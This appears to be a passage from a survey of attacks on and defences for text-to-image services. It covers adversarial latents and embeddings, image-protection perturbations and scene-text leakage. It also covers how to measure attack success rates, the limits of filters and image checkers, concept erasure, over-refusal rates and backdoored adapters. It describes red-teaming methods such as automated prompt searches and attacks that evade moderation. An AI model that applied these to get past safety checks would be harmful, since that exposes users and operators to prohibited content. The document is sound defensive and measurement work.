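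The changed latent also has to be one that the service might produce by chance. The limit on $d_i$ allows large changes relative to the starting numbers, which have a standard deviation of 1, so the researchers tested whether each changed latent still looked like Gaussian noise. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 12.7% of SAGE's successful latents failed this test, compared with 75.0% for a standard attack method. Combined with the human checks, these rates mean that about 70% of SAGE's searches found a real failure from plausible noise, compared with about 3% for the standard method.

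Calling these latents "plausible" is a weak claim, because the main statistical test measures only the mix of values, not their arrangement. The same numbers sorted from smallest to largest would pass, though no random generator would realistically produce them in that order. Better evidence is that the bad latents form connected regions, in which nearby latents fail in the same way, and that Liu and colleagues also obtained such failures by ordinary random sampling.

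Some of the latents produced distorted pictures whatever the prompt. Others gave a natural-looking picture of a suitable background without the object, as if the dog prompt had produced an empty lawn. For five kinds of object, chosen because SAGE had found them fragile, random noise produced pictures unrelated to the prompt 2.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% on version 1.5 and 50.5% on the older model GLIDE. Rates for other objects are presumably lower.

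Repeating a prompt with new noise helps show whether the wording or the noise caused a failure. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but replacing "and" with "fighting" left the cat out of 97% of the pictures. A failure that persists across so many changes of noise comes from the wording. The noise is the more likely cause if the failure disappears on the next attempt. At a failure rate of 2.7%, two independent attempts would both fail only about once in 1,400 cases.

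To use bad noise against someone else, an adversary has to control the seed or write to the latent. A user who picks a bad seed mostly spoils their own picture. A seed gives limited control because it only selects one of the arrays the random generator can produce, while someone with direct access to the latent can set all 16,384 numbers. The operator can choose a new seed on the server for every attempt and record it, so that staff can reproduce a picture a user complains about.

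SAGE's tests on a single token show how much direct access to the embedding helps an attacker. SAGE added one extra vector to the prompt "a photo of a cat", and the model drew a car instead. The vector matches no word in the vocabulary, so a remote user could not type it. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, such searches succeeded 87.5% of the time by human judgement, with success defined as more than 80% of random pictures failing. Searches restricted to ordinary words succeeded 59.8% of the time, even though only 10% of the pictures had to fail. The attacks succeeded slightly less often on DeepFloyd, which uses the larger T5 encoder, at 84.2% for added vectors and 52.1% for ordinary words.

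Comparing embeddings would not reliably expose the added vector. The altered cat prompt had a CLIP similarity of 0.742 to the original and 0.546 to "a photo of a car", yet the model drew a car. Checking only that the embedding was still closer to "cat" than to "car" would have missed the change.

*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests that search embeddings or latents directly. These tests suggest that erasing a concept from a model may make it harder to reach without removing it completely.

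### How an uploaded picture reaches the latent

Uploading a picture gives a user far more influence over the latent than choosing a seed. The service runs the picture $x$ through the image encoder $\mathcal{E}$, adds noise to the result, and starts denoising from there:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\mathcal{E}(x) + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is close to 1 when the service adds little noise and close to 0 when it adds a lot. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.25$, the service multiplies the picture's latent by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87, so the picture may keep its general layout while most of the details change. To edit only part of a picture, the service also holds the rest fixed. Image-prompt adapters instead feed the picture in alongside the text embedding.

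Owners of photographs can use this path to protect them. A person who posts a photograph online has no access to a stranger's editing software, but the photograph itself will pass through the editor's encoder. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, use this in a tool called PhotoGuard. It adds a change $\delta$, too small for people to notice, that solves

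$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le b$$

The target $z_{\text{target}}$ might be the latent of a plain grey picture, and $b$ is the largest change allowed to any colour value. People still see the original photograph, but the editor starts from a latent close to $z_{\text{target}}$.

The prompt still has its usual effect, however. In one example, someone asks the editor to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding scene. With the photograph protected this way, the result has visible flaws, but the men still wear wedding suits. A stronger version of PhotoGuard replaces the encoder in the formula with the whole editing process, so that the finished picture, not just the latent, moves toward the target. This version removes the wedding suits, but it needs so much memory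 that even on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes, the researchers had to compute the change from only a few denoising steps.

They compared 60 edits of protected and unprotected pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using FID to measure the distance between the two groups. A larger distance means the protection disrupted the edits more. The distance was 82.6 when the protection was random noise of the same strength, 130.6 for the encoder version and 167.6 for the stronger version. Sixty pictures are few for FID, but a measure of structural similarity ranked the three protections in the same order.

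Glaze, an earlier tool from the developers of Nightshade, has a similar objective but protects an artist's style against someone who trains a model on the artist's pictures. *Glaze* (2023) gives the problem as

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\, \Phi(\Omega(x,S))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < b$$

Here $\Phi$ computes the picture's features, $\Omega(x,S)$ is a copy of the picture redrawn by another program in a different style $S$, such as Van Gogh's, and $|\delta|$ measures how visible the change is to people. The copy shows the same subject in the same place, so the small permitted change goes almost entirely into altering the style. With PhotoGuard's grey target, some of it would go into altering the subject and layout instead. A model trained on the protected pictures learns to associate the artist's name with something closer to the other style. More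 than 93% of the artists surveyed thought that Glaze protected their styles effectively.

That survey measured protection against the training methods of 2023. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later work showing that Glaze's changes follow patterns that recur across images, so they can be removed.

### Whether the altered picture still works in a real editor

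PhotoGuard's calculation assumes that the editor will encode the picture at the size for which the owner protected it. Phones often take photographs of 12 megapixels or more, and current editors shrink them to between about 0.25 and 4 megapixels first. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, measure what remains with

$$D_s(\delta) = \frac{\lVert \mathcal{E}(R_s(x+\delta)) - \mathcal{E}(R_s(x)) \rVert_2}{\lVert \mathcal{E}(R_s(x)) \rVert_2}$$

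where $R_s$ shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of $s$. If $D_s$ is 0.5, the protection has moved the latent by half the latent's own length.

A protective change that resembles fine random noise mostly averages out when the picture shrinks. At $s = 3$, nine pixels become one, and only about a ninth of the change's energy remains. In tests on two-megapixel photographs, a protection computed at full size altered the edit by 0.157 on a scale of perceived difference when the editor did not shrink the photograph. The difference fell to 0.077 at $s = 2$ and 0.044 at $s = 3$.

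The owner does not know which size $s$ an editor will use. Averaging over many sizes helps, but it can leave the largest and smallest sizes poorly protected. Guo and colleagues instead keep improving the protection at the size where it is currently weakest. On two FLUX.2 editors, their method disrupted edits at the worst size 2.3 to 2.4 times as much as the strongest published alternative. The method still requires access to the image encoder, which is public for these editors.

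Their experiments also show that moving the latent a long way does not necessarily spoil the edit. With the smaller FLUX.2 model, altering broad, gradual patterns in the picture changed the edits most, while altering somewhat finer patterns moved the latent most. An owner who measures only distance in latent space may therefore overestimate the protection.

Tang and Bharati (2026) are more optimistic in *PREEMPT*, concluding that compression, blurring and cropping are generally not enough to defeat existing protections. But this test compared the processed pictures with the originals before any AI had edited them, so it shows only that the protective change still affects measured features, not that it still disrupts an edit. In a separate test with an older editor, PhotoGuard reduced the average similarity between the edited pictures and the originals from 0.729 to 0.453.

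Commercial editors are harder to defend against because their encoders are private. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, found that PhotoGuard and similar tools had little effect on them. Their own method targets the service's moderation instead of the latent. It alters a photograph so that the moderation mistakes it for a prohibited picture and the service refuses to edit it. This worked more than 88% of the time on editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The owner cannot edit the altered photograph there either, and the protection may stop working if the operator makes its moderation more accurate.

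Attackers can also target an image editor through its input picture. With white-box access to open editing models, Wang, Ge and Wang (2025) found in *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* that an altered picture can override a fixed, harmless prompt. So even an app whose only option is a "change the colour of the shirt" button needs to check both the uploaded picture and the finished one.

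### Latents altered in transit

In the attacks on uploaded pictures, the attacker changes the picture and the encoder computes the latent. Xi and Zhu (2025), in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*, consider an attacker who changes the latent directly as it travels between two devices. They study semantic communication, a proposed kind of wireless system, rather than a text-to-image service. To save bandwidth, the sender transmits a compact latent $z = f(x)$ instead of the picture $x$, and the receiver decodes it as $\hat{x} = g(z)$. Every device uses the same public encoder $f$ and decoder $g$, much as phones today share standard formats.

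The attacker intercepts $z$ and sends on a different latent, $z'$. If the sender's picture shows a cat, the receiver might get a tiger. Xi and Zhu compute a $z'$ that decodes into a natural picture, either by editing the latent with a diffusion model or by adjusting it gradually using the public decoder. They report that both methods can change the content substantially while the latent's statistics stay normal, so a receiver who checked only those statistics would probably miss the change. Adding random noise to the latent would give the attack away, because the decoded picture would be blurred or speckled.

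The systems they describe do not check whether a latent has been altered in transit. The usual remedy is an authentication code, a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key and the receiver recomputes. The tags match only if the receiver recovers exactly the same bits. In Xi and Zhu's model the radio channel adds noise, so even a latent that no one has tampered with arrives slightly changed. The receiver would have to correct the transmission errors before checking the tag.

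In a typical image service, the latent never leaves the operator's machines, so an attacker who can reach it has already broken into the host. Latents could travel over a network if an operator ran the denoiser and decoder in different data centres, or sent latents to users' phones for decoding. An ordinary encrypted connection would protect them in transit, because it delivers exact bits and detects tampering.

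### Words drawn inside the picture

Current image models can draw legible signs, labels and captions. The user puts the words to be drawn in the same prompt as the description of the scene, and the text encoder processes both together. Li and colleagues found that the meaning of the words to be drawn often affects the rest of the picture. In one example, the prompt describes a bus station with a large sign that says "A brown leather suitcase by the door", and the picture contains a suitcase as well as the sign.

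To measure this, the researchers wrote 60 harmless goals, such as adding a dog, putting a person in a red jacket or giving the whole picture a watercolour style. They stated each goal only in the text meant to appear on the sign or caption, and made six versions with different wordings and scenes. A program then blurred or covered the lettering in each picture so that an automated judge could not read it, and the judge estimated whether the goal had appeared elsewhere in the picture.

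| Model | Requested words drawn legibly | Average leakage score (0 to 1) | Goals that leaked in at least one of six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-2-dev | 55.6% | 0.644 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 57.3% | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 73.7% | 0.379 | 78.3% |
| LongCat | 74.0% | 0.382 | 71.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 92.1% | 0.727 | 98.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 94.3% | 0.669 | 98.3% |

The last column suits a threat model in which the attacker can try several versions, but it overstates what happens with a single prompt. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of the leaks the automated judge reported, but found that it had missed about 18%.

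To test whether the models drew the suitcase simply because suitcases belong in bus stations, the researchers also generated the same scenes with unrelated or meaningless words on the sign. None of those pictures met the threshold for a leak. The two commercial models drew the words most accurately and also had the highest leakage scores, so poor lettering does not fully explain the leaks either.

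Leakage is not always a mistake. A shopkeeper who wants a poster with the words "fresh strawberries" would probably be glad to see some strawberries, but a park manager who asks for a sign reading "no dogs" may not want a dog beside it. The prompt often doesn't make clear whether the user wants the object in the picture, so a leakage score is a better measure of how strongly the model reacts to the words than of how often users would complain.

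The design of newer models helps explain the effect. In FLUX-2-dev, the vectors for the text and the image patches pass through the same layers, so the words for a sign can influence any part of the scene. The researchers looked at intermediate stages of denoising and found that the content of the scene emerged before the letters became legible, so the words had already affected the surrounding picture by the time the model had formed the sign.

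An attacker needs only an ordinary account to exploit this. Li and colleagues report that harmful meanings can leak in the same way, and that rewriting the prompt helps less than usual because the service has to preserve the words the user wants displayed.

Their main mitigation masks the parts of the text embedding that carry most of the meaning of the displayed words for the first 20 denoising steps, then restores them so that the model can draw the letters. On 120 prompts designed to cause harmful leakage in FLUX-2-dev, this reduced the share that leaked from 97.5% to 65.0%. The share of words drawn correctly fell from 98.5% to 95.0% on one set of ordinary prompts, and from 93.7% to 86.7% on another whose pictures contained several pieces of text. The researchers tried the method on only one model.

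Masking requires direct access to the embedding, so a company that uses someone else's model through an API cannot do it. For such companies, Li and colleagues suggest a prompt rewriter that takes leakage into account, but have not measured how well it would work. When the words are a simple caption, a company could also have the model generate only the scene, then add the caption with graphics software. The image model would then never receive the words, but the company would still have to check them.

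## How defences are measured against a stated adversary

Masking part of the text embedding reduced harmful leakage, but that test doesn't show how often an attacker with ten tries would succeed. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's stated criterion for success. It assumes an adversary with a certain number of tries, a query limit and some knowledge of the defence, and it depends on a judge to decide what counts as success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare rates that rest on different assumptions and draw conclusions the rates can't support. Their examples come from language models, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

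### How the number of tries changes the rate

Let $g$ be a goal drawn from a list $G$, such as one particular prohibited scene, and let the attacker have $K$ tries at it. If $I_k$ is the result of try $k$, and the judge $J$ gives 1 for a success and 0 for anything else, including a refusal, the rate is

$$\text{ASR}_K = \Pr_{g \sim G}\Big[\max_{k \le K} J(I_k, g) = 1\Big]$$

Taking the maximum means that one success is enough, however many other tries fail. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of success. With one try the success rate is 5%, and with 20 independent tries it is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Two studies of the same service could correctly report these two figures because they allowed different numbers of tries.

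Chouldechova and colleagues submitted plain harmful requests to the language model Llama 2, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary widely. They got at least one prohibited answer for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 elaborate attacks had an 88% success rate. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but most of that attack's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

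Real tries are rarely independent, because some goals are much easier than others. An average of 5% per try can hide very different situations:

| How the 5% average arises | Goals achieved at least once in 20 tries |
|---|---|
| Every goal has a 5% chance per try | 64% |
| Half the goals have a 10% chance, the rest none | 44% |
| One goal in twenty always succeeds, the rest never | 5% |

The last row resembles a strict prompt filter that gives the same answer every time. If the attacker only repeats the same request, 20 tries can achieve an average success rate of at most 64%.

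An attacker who learns from each result can do better. In the main tests in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026), a search program had 20 rounds to revise each prompt. In a separate test on an open model, its success rate kept rising until about round 250. At three images a round, that is about 750 images for each starting prompt, and the operator of a hosted service would have a fair chance of noticing that many. A reported result therefore needs to include both the number of tries and the reason the attacker would stop there.

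### How the judge changes the rate

Ma and colleagues also attacked a commercial Stable Diffusion service with only black-box access. They began with 30 harmless prompts in each of 11 categories of harm. A revised prompt counted as a success if the service accepted it and a judge flagged at least one of three images. With Gemma, a general-purpose model from Google, as the judge, the success rate was 50.45%. With LLaVA Guard, a model trained to moderate images, it was 38.00%, and with Google's SafeSearch it was 1.15%.

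SafeSearch mainly detects adult and violent content and flags it cautiously, so it misses many harms in the other categories. Gemma overcounts harms, because the search program also used it for guidance and had 20 rounds to find images that Gemma would flag. Even the 50.45% figure treats three images as one attempt. If the three were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per image would be about 21%.

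Three trained annotators then rated results from four open models. For FLUX.1, all three called the attack a success in 2.0% of cases, at least two did in 11.0%, and at least one did in 37.0%. Gemma's rate for the same model was 58.71%. The comparison exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because the annotators rated single images while Gemma's rate allowed three chances to find a harmful one. Even so, any one of these rates alone gives an incomplete picture of how often the attack succeeds.

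Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

If the true success rate is 5%, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but counts 10% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%, and most of the reported successes are false. Using the same judge on every system doesn't make the results comparable if it makes different errors on different systems. In one example, two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other.

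Evaluations often use image checkers as judges, and the checkers' accuracy varies widely. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three checkers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's checker matched the human labels 59.0% of the time, a checker from the Unsafe Diffusion project 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service 89.2%.

Rankings seem to vary less between judges than absolute rates do. Four classifiers in *No Safe Dose* (2026) gave unsafe rates from 9.2% to 19.3% for the same set of training conditions, but all four ranked the full-scale versions of the model in the same order. The three judges on the commercial Stable Diffusion service also produced the same ranking of the four attacks that Ma and colleagues compared. An imperfect judge can therefore help an operator tell which of two defences works better, provided that it makes similar errors on both.

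### Which harms a test covers

A success rate also depends on which attacker goals are tested. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a test set of 6,432 prompts built to cover more than nudity and violence. Its 14 kinds of risk, which include drug crime, theft, logos, copyrighted cartoon characters and political figures, are derived from the usage policies of seven platforms and companies.

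The researchers started with 12,251 prompts, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a clearer and more uniform style, and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o proposed categories, which people checked. The researchers then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, discarded prompts whose pictures lacked the intended content, and wrote down what made the remaining pictures risky. These written reasons make judging easier because the judge can look for something specific, such as a particular logo, instead of deciding whether a picture is "unsafe". Given these reasons, a model with only 3 billion parameters classified 91.8% of images correctly.

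Checking the pictures guards against a problem Chouldechova and colleagues found in a test set for language models. Of its ten prompts about prohibited political activities, only one was a request for something that clearly broke OpenAI's policy, so a system that answered the other nine would have looked less safe than it was.

A test limited to nudity would overstate the safety of the image model PixArt-α. It produced explicit pornography for 20.8% of the relevant prompts, far below the 70.7% to 97.6% for the other seven models, but it produced prohibited scenes of weapons and conflict for 92.8% of prompts. Its average over the 14 categories was 77.4%, close to the 79.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A prompt counts as successful if either of two images is risky. The rates for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are probably too high relative to the others, because the researchers used these two models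 to select the prompts.

### Prompt filters and image checkers

Prompt filters are meant to stop users who ask for prohibited images in plain words, and image checkers are meant to catch recognisably prohibited images when the wording gets past the filter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added both to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how many prompts still produced a risky image.

| Control | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Logos | Average of 14 categories |
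|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 84.6% | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| Keyword filter | 2.1% | 22.2% | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 1.3% | 11.0% | 62.7% | 24.7% |
| Nudity-focused image checker | 17.2% | 81.6% | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| Q16 image checker | 83.4% | 36.5% | 72.0% | 51.0% |
| All four together | 0.0% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 8.9% |

The paper gives the text classifier's average as 17.0%, but the classifier's rates across the 14 categories average 24.7%. The keyword filter's success is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers compiled its word list for these categories. More importantly, the table contains no harmless prompts, so a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero in every column.

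*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often text-to-image systems refuse harmless prompts, using 4,600 that sound risky, such as one about fireworks in the game Minecraft. On a subset about private individuals, Google's Imagen 3 refused 36.0%, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an image checker refused none. Across the systems and categories tested, safer responses to harmful prompts tended to go with more refusals of harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898). Refusal rates in everyday use are certainly lower, because the researchers kept prompts that another model tended to refuse.

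Both kinds of control have trouble with pictures that are harmful because of how someone will use them. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent image generators on 669 requests for images such as fabricated records, fake app screens and diagrams giving dangerous instructions. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average, and GPT-Image-2, the strictest, refused 5.38%.

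Five dedicated image checkers also missed most of the harmful images. Given only the image, they detected between 1.6% and 44.0% of 500 harmful images. On 200 harmless images of similar kinds, four of them wrongly flagged at most 1%, and the fifth flagged 5.5%. GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy detected 62.6% of the harmful images. It detected 90.8% when Zhu and colleagues had it check separately for relevant content, real harm, visual support for that harm and any innocent context. This took an average of 1.57 model calls per image instead of one. With these separate checks, GPT-5.4 flagged none of the 200 harmless images, though that result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.5%.

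The harmful pairs in TwoHamsters are a similar challenge, because each concept is innocent by itself. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's checker detected none of the resulting images, LLaVA Guard 46.86% and Q16 52.93%. Training on such pairs helped, but much less when the test used pairs that were absent from the training data:

| Image checker | Recall before training | Recall after training, familiar pairs | Recall after training, unseen pairs |
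|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.46% | 90.56% | 68.26% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.74% | 84.87% | 69.89% |

Recall is the share of harmful images that the checker detects. MultiHeaded's gain came with many false alarms. Judging by its published scores, about a third of the images it flagged in the familiar-pairs test were safe, and about half in the unseen-pairs test. The last column is the relevant one for a deliberate adversary, who can always look for a new pair.

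### Checks that use both the prompt and the picture

Checking the prompt and image together can catch a user whose prompt and image each look acceptable alone. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the moderation model Llama Guard 4 detected 14.6% of harmful images when given only the image and 43.0% when also given the prompt. It flagged none of the harmless images in either case. OpenAI's image service also analyses uploaded images and prompts together for signs of a malicious edit, but its system card includes no separate result for that check.

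The best result in TwoHamsters came from a simpler combination of a text classifier and Q16. It detected 92.10% of the harmful cases (recall), and 96.82% of the cases it flagged were harmful (precision). The precision was this high partly because the test had more than ten harmful samples for each safe one. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply that the combination wrongly flagged about 35% of the safe samples. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a service with these error rates would refuse roughly 380 safe requests for each harmful one it stopped.

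A joint check must still identify what makes the combination harmful, and it may miss a meaning that is new or local to one community. It also does not protect a user when a browser extension changes their prompt from "white dog" to "black dog", because the picture matches the altered prompt.

### Erasing concepts from the model

Concept erasure changes a model's weights, or steers it during generation, so that it no longer generates images of a chosen subject. Changing the weights offers some protection against an adversary who downloads the model and runs it without filters, but this protection is limited because the adversary can also retrain the model.

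Stronger erasure usually does more damage to ordinary pictures. In tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the erasure method UCE cut the success rate of violent prompts from 74.2% to 37.5%. RECE cut it to 20.0% but changed harmless pictures more (an FID of 23.05, compared with 16.60 for UCE). Results also depend on the subject being erased. A third method, SPEED, cut the rate of risky pictures of political figures from 91.4% to 20.1%, and pictures matched their prompts as well as before. For cartoon characters, the rate rose slightly, from 82.6% to 85.4%, perhaps because the characters look so different from one another.

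Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested nine defence methods on SDXL, using ten harmful pairs of concepts. KSCU was the most effective by their main measure, raising the defence rate from 22.75% to 44.62%. Much of that gain came from drawing less of what the prompt requested, since the share of pictures containing both concepts fell from 81.28% to 61.00%. Among pictures that contained both, the share that was safe rose only from 6.22% to 13.13%.

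They also tested prompts for pairs that the method had not erased. SDXL drew both concepts for 88.52% of these prompts before erasure and 71.41% afterwards. The drop is a loss of usefulness, as the researchers say, but the prompts came from the harmful part of TwoHamsters. The 71.41% therefore also measures how exposed the model remains to an attacker who picks a pair the method had not erased.

### Account limits and checks on downloaded files

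Account monitoring is a defence against attackers who need many tries. Suppose an operator suspends an account after five refusals, and each try has a 5% chance of success and is refused if it fails. The attacker's chance of succeeding before suspension is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, compared with 64% for 20 tries. An attacker with four accounts would get all 20 tries, so the limit has to cover linked accounts.

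The limit also catches honest users. If a service wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests, an honest user who makes 100 requests has about a 5% chance of being refused at least five times. If it wrongly refuses 5%, the chance is more than half. An operator with an overcautious filter should therefore review accounts before suspending them.

Few published measurements show how well monitoring works. In its system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI describes using automated and human review to detect biological misuse, and suspending some accounts that show a continuing pattern. It doesn't report how many abusers this process finds or how many innocent users it affects. Monitoring can't stop someone who succeeds on the first attempt with a prompt copied from someone else, or anyone who runs a model on their own computer.

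Verifying downloaded weights defends against suppliers who tamper with a model or adapter. A fingerprint check practically never rejects a genuine file, but it gives no protection if the publisher planted a backdoor. Customised files need a scan of the weights instead. Even in the better of the two tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, the scan wrongly flagged about a third of the clean adapters. Neither method protects against a user who types a harmful request into a genuine model.

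### Testing against someone who knows the defence

A test with existing attacks measures how well a defence handles those attacks. A deliberate adversary will choose whichever one works best, so the relevant rate is

$$R = \max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}_K(a)$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks that the stated adversary could carry out, including new ones designed around the defence. Each attack that testers try gives only a lower bound on $R$.

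The difference can be very large. JPEG compression stopped nearly all of the basic attacks on training captions but very few of the adapted ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that the keyword filter, which had done well on plain prompts, let through many prompts built to avoid its listed words. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack aimed at image checkers raised the chance that DALL·E 3 would produce a prohibited picture from zero to over 50%.

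The 90.8% detection rate in *FVH-Bench* warrants caution because Zhu and colleagues designed the checker around the same five harmful functions that organise their prompts, and nobody revised an image to get past it. The result is good evidence that asking more specific questions helps detect images of this kind, but only weak evidence of how well the checker would work against an attacker who knows the questions.

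It seems best to report two attack success rates, one for attackers who don't know the defence and one for attackers who do. Keeping settings secret can stop some attacks. In White Circle's tests, attacks trained against lenient moderation never worked under the strict setting. But attackers can learn about a defence from former employees, by probing the service and observing its refusals, or by studying the public checkers that many operators use. A wide gap between the two rates shows that the defence depends on secrecy.

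### From a bare model to a deployed system

The filters in the table above reduced Stable Diffusion 1.4's rate for explicit pornography from 97.6% to zero without changing the model. A rate measured on the model alone is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a service that adds good filters. It can't be used to rank services either, because a service with a safer model may have weaker checks.

The same holds for wrongful refusals. Cheng and colleagues sent harmless prompts about private individuals to DALL·E 3 through the API, which refused 7.5% of them, and through ChatGPT, which refused 88.0%. Someone who tested only the API would have badly underestimated how often ChatGPT refused such prompts.

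OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports how much the chat model adds to the protection of the company's next image generator. OpenAI replayed thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get past the safeguards. With only the prompt and image blocks, 4.5% of the results broke policy, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse, violations fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. A company that buys access to the image generator without the chat model would get a different balance of violations and wrongful refusals.

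A deployed system can also have routes of attack that a test of the bare model doesn't cover. Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested GPT-Image-2 with harmful concept pairs in three ways. Among the pictures that contained both concepts, 4.22% were safe when the request was text alone, 22.76% when the user supplied two pictures to merge, and 26.90% when the user asked for an edit to one picture. Text-only requests were the least safe here, but another service might differ, and a rewriter or web search adds further routes.

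Test results also go out of date. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a system card for Images 2.6, so the detailed figures for Images 2.5 describe an earlier system. A useful test report states the version, the settings and how the requests reached the system.

### Which control answers which adversary

The matrix below matches each adversary with the attack surface they can reach. The last column gives the minimum a test should allow that adversary, because a control that looks strong when tested with a single attempt or an unaltered file may fail under realistic conditions.

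| Adversary | Reachable surface | Relevant control | What a test should allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who types plain requests | Prompt box, uploaded pictures | Prompt filter, image checker, joint check | Several rewordings, and all the harms the policy covers |
| User with a borrowed prompt | Prompt box | Filter that recognises variants; image checker | Small changes to the prompt and repeated tries |
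| Person running an automated search | Prompt box or programming interface, through many accounts | Limits across linked accounts; image checker | A stated query budget and learning from refusals |
| Person running open weights | Every part of the model | Choice of training data; concept erasure before release | Removal of filters, and further training |
| Author of a copied prompt or maker of an enhancement tool | Text before it reaches the service | Display of the final prompt | A victim who doesn't examine the prompt closely |
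| Supplier of a model or adapter | Tokenizer, encoder, denoiser or add-on file | Fingerprints; weight scans; test prompts | A trigger that the tester doesn't know |
| Person who posts altered pictures for others to upload | Image encoder, through an innocent user | Encoder that resists small changes; check on uploads | Knowledge of the encoder, but also resizing and compression |
| Thief of an account key | A customer's account and its permissions | Key replacement; spending and network limits; content monitoring | A valid login and the customer's normal quota |
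| Person who scrapes a gallery | Public pages and search queries | Rate limits across linked accounts | Many accounts and slow collection |
| Person who plants training pictures | Web pages that a crawler visits | Caption checks and data filtering | Pictures designed to pass the filter |
| Intruder on the operator's machines | Text embedding, diffusion latent and activations | Host security; image checker on a separate machine | Changes made after the prompt filter has finished |
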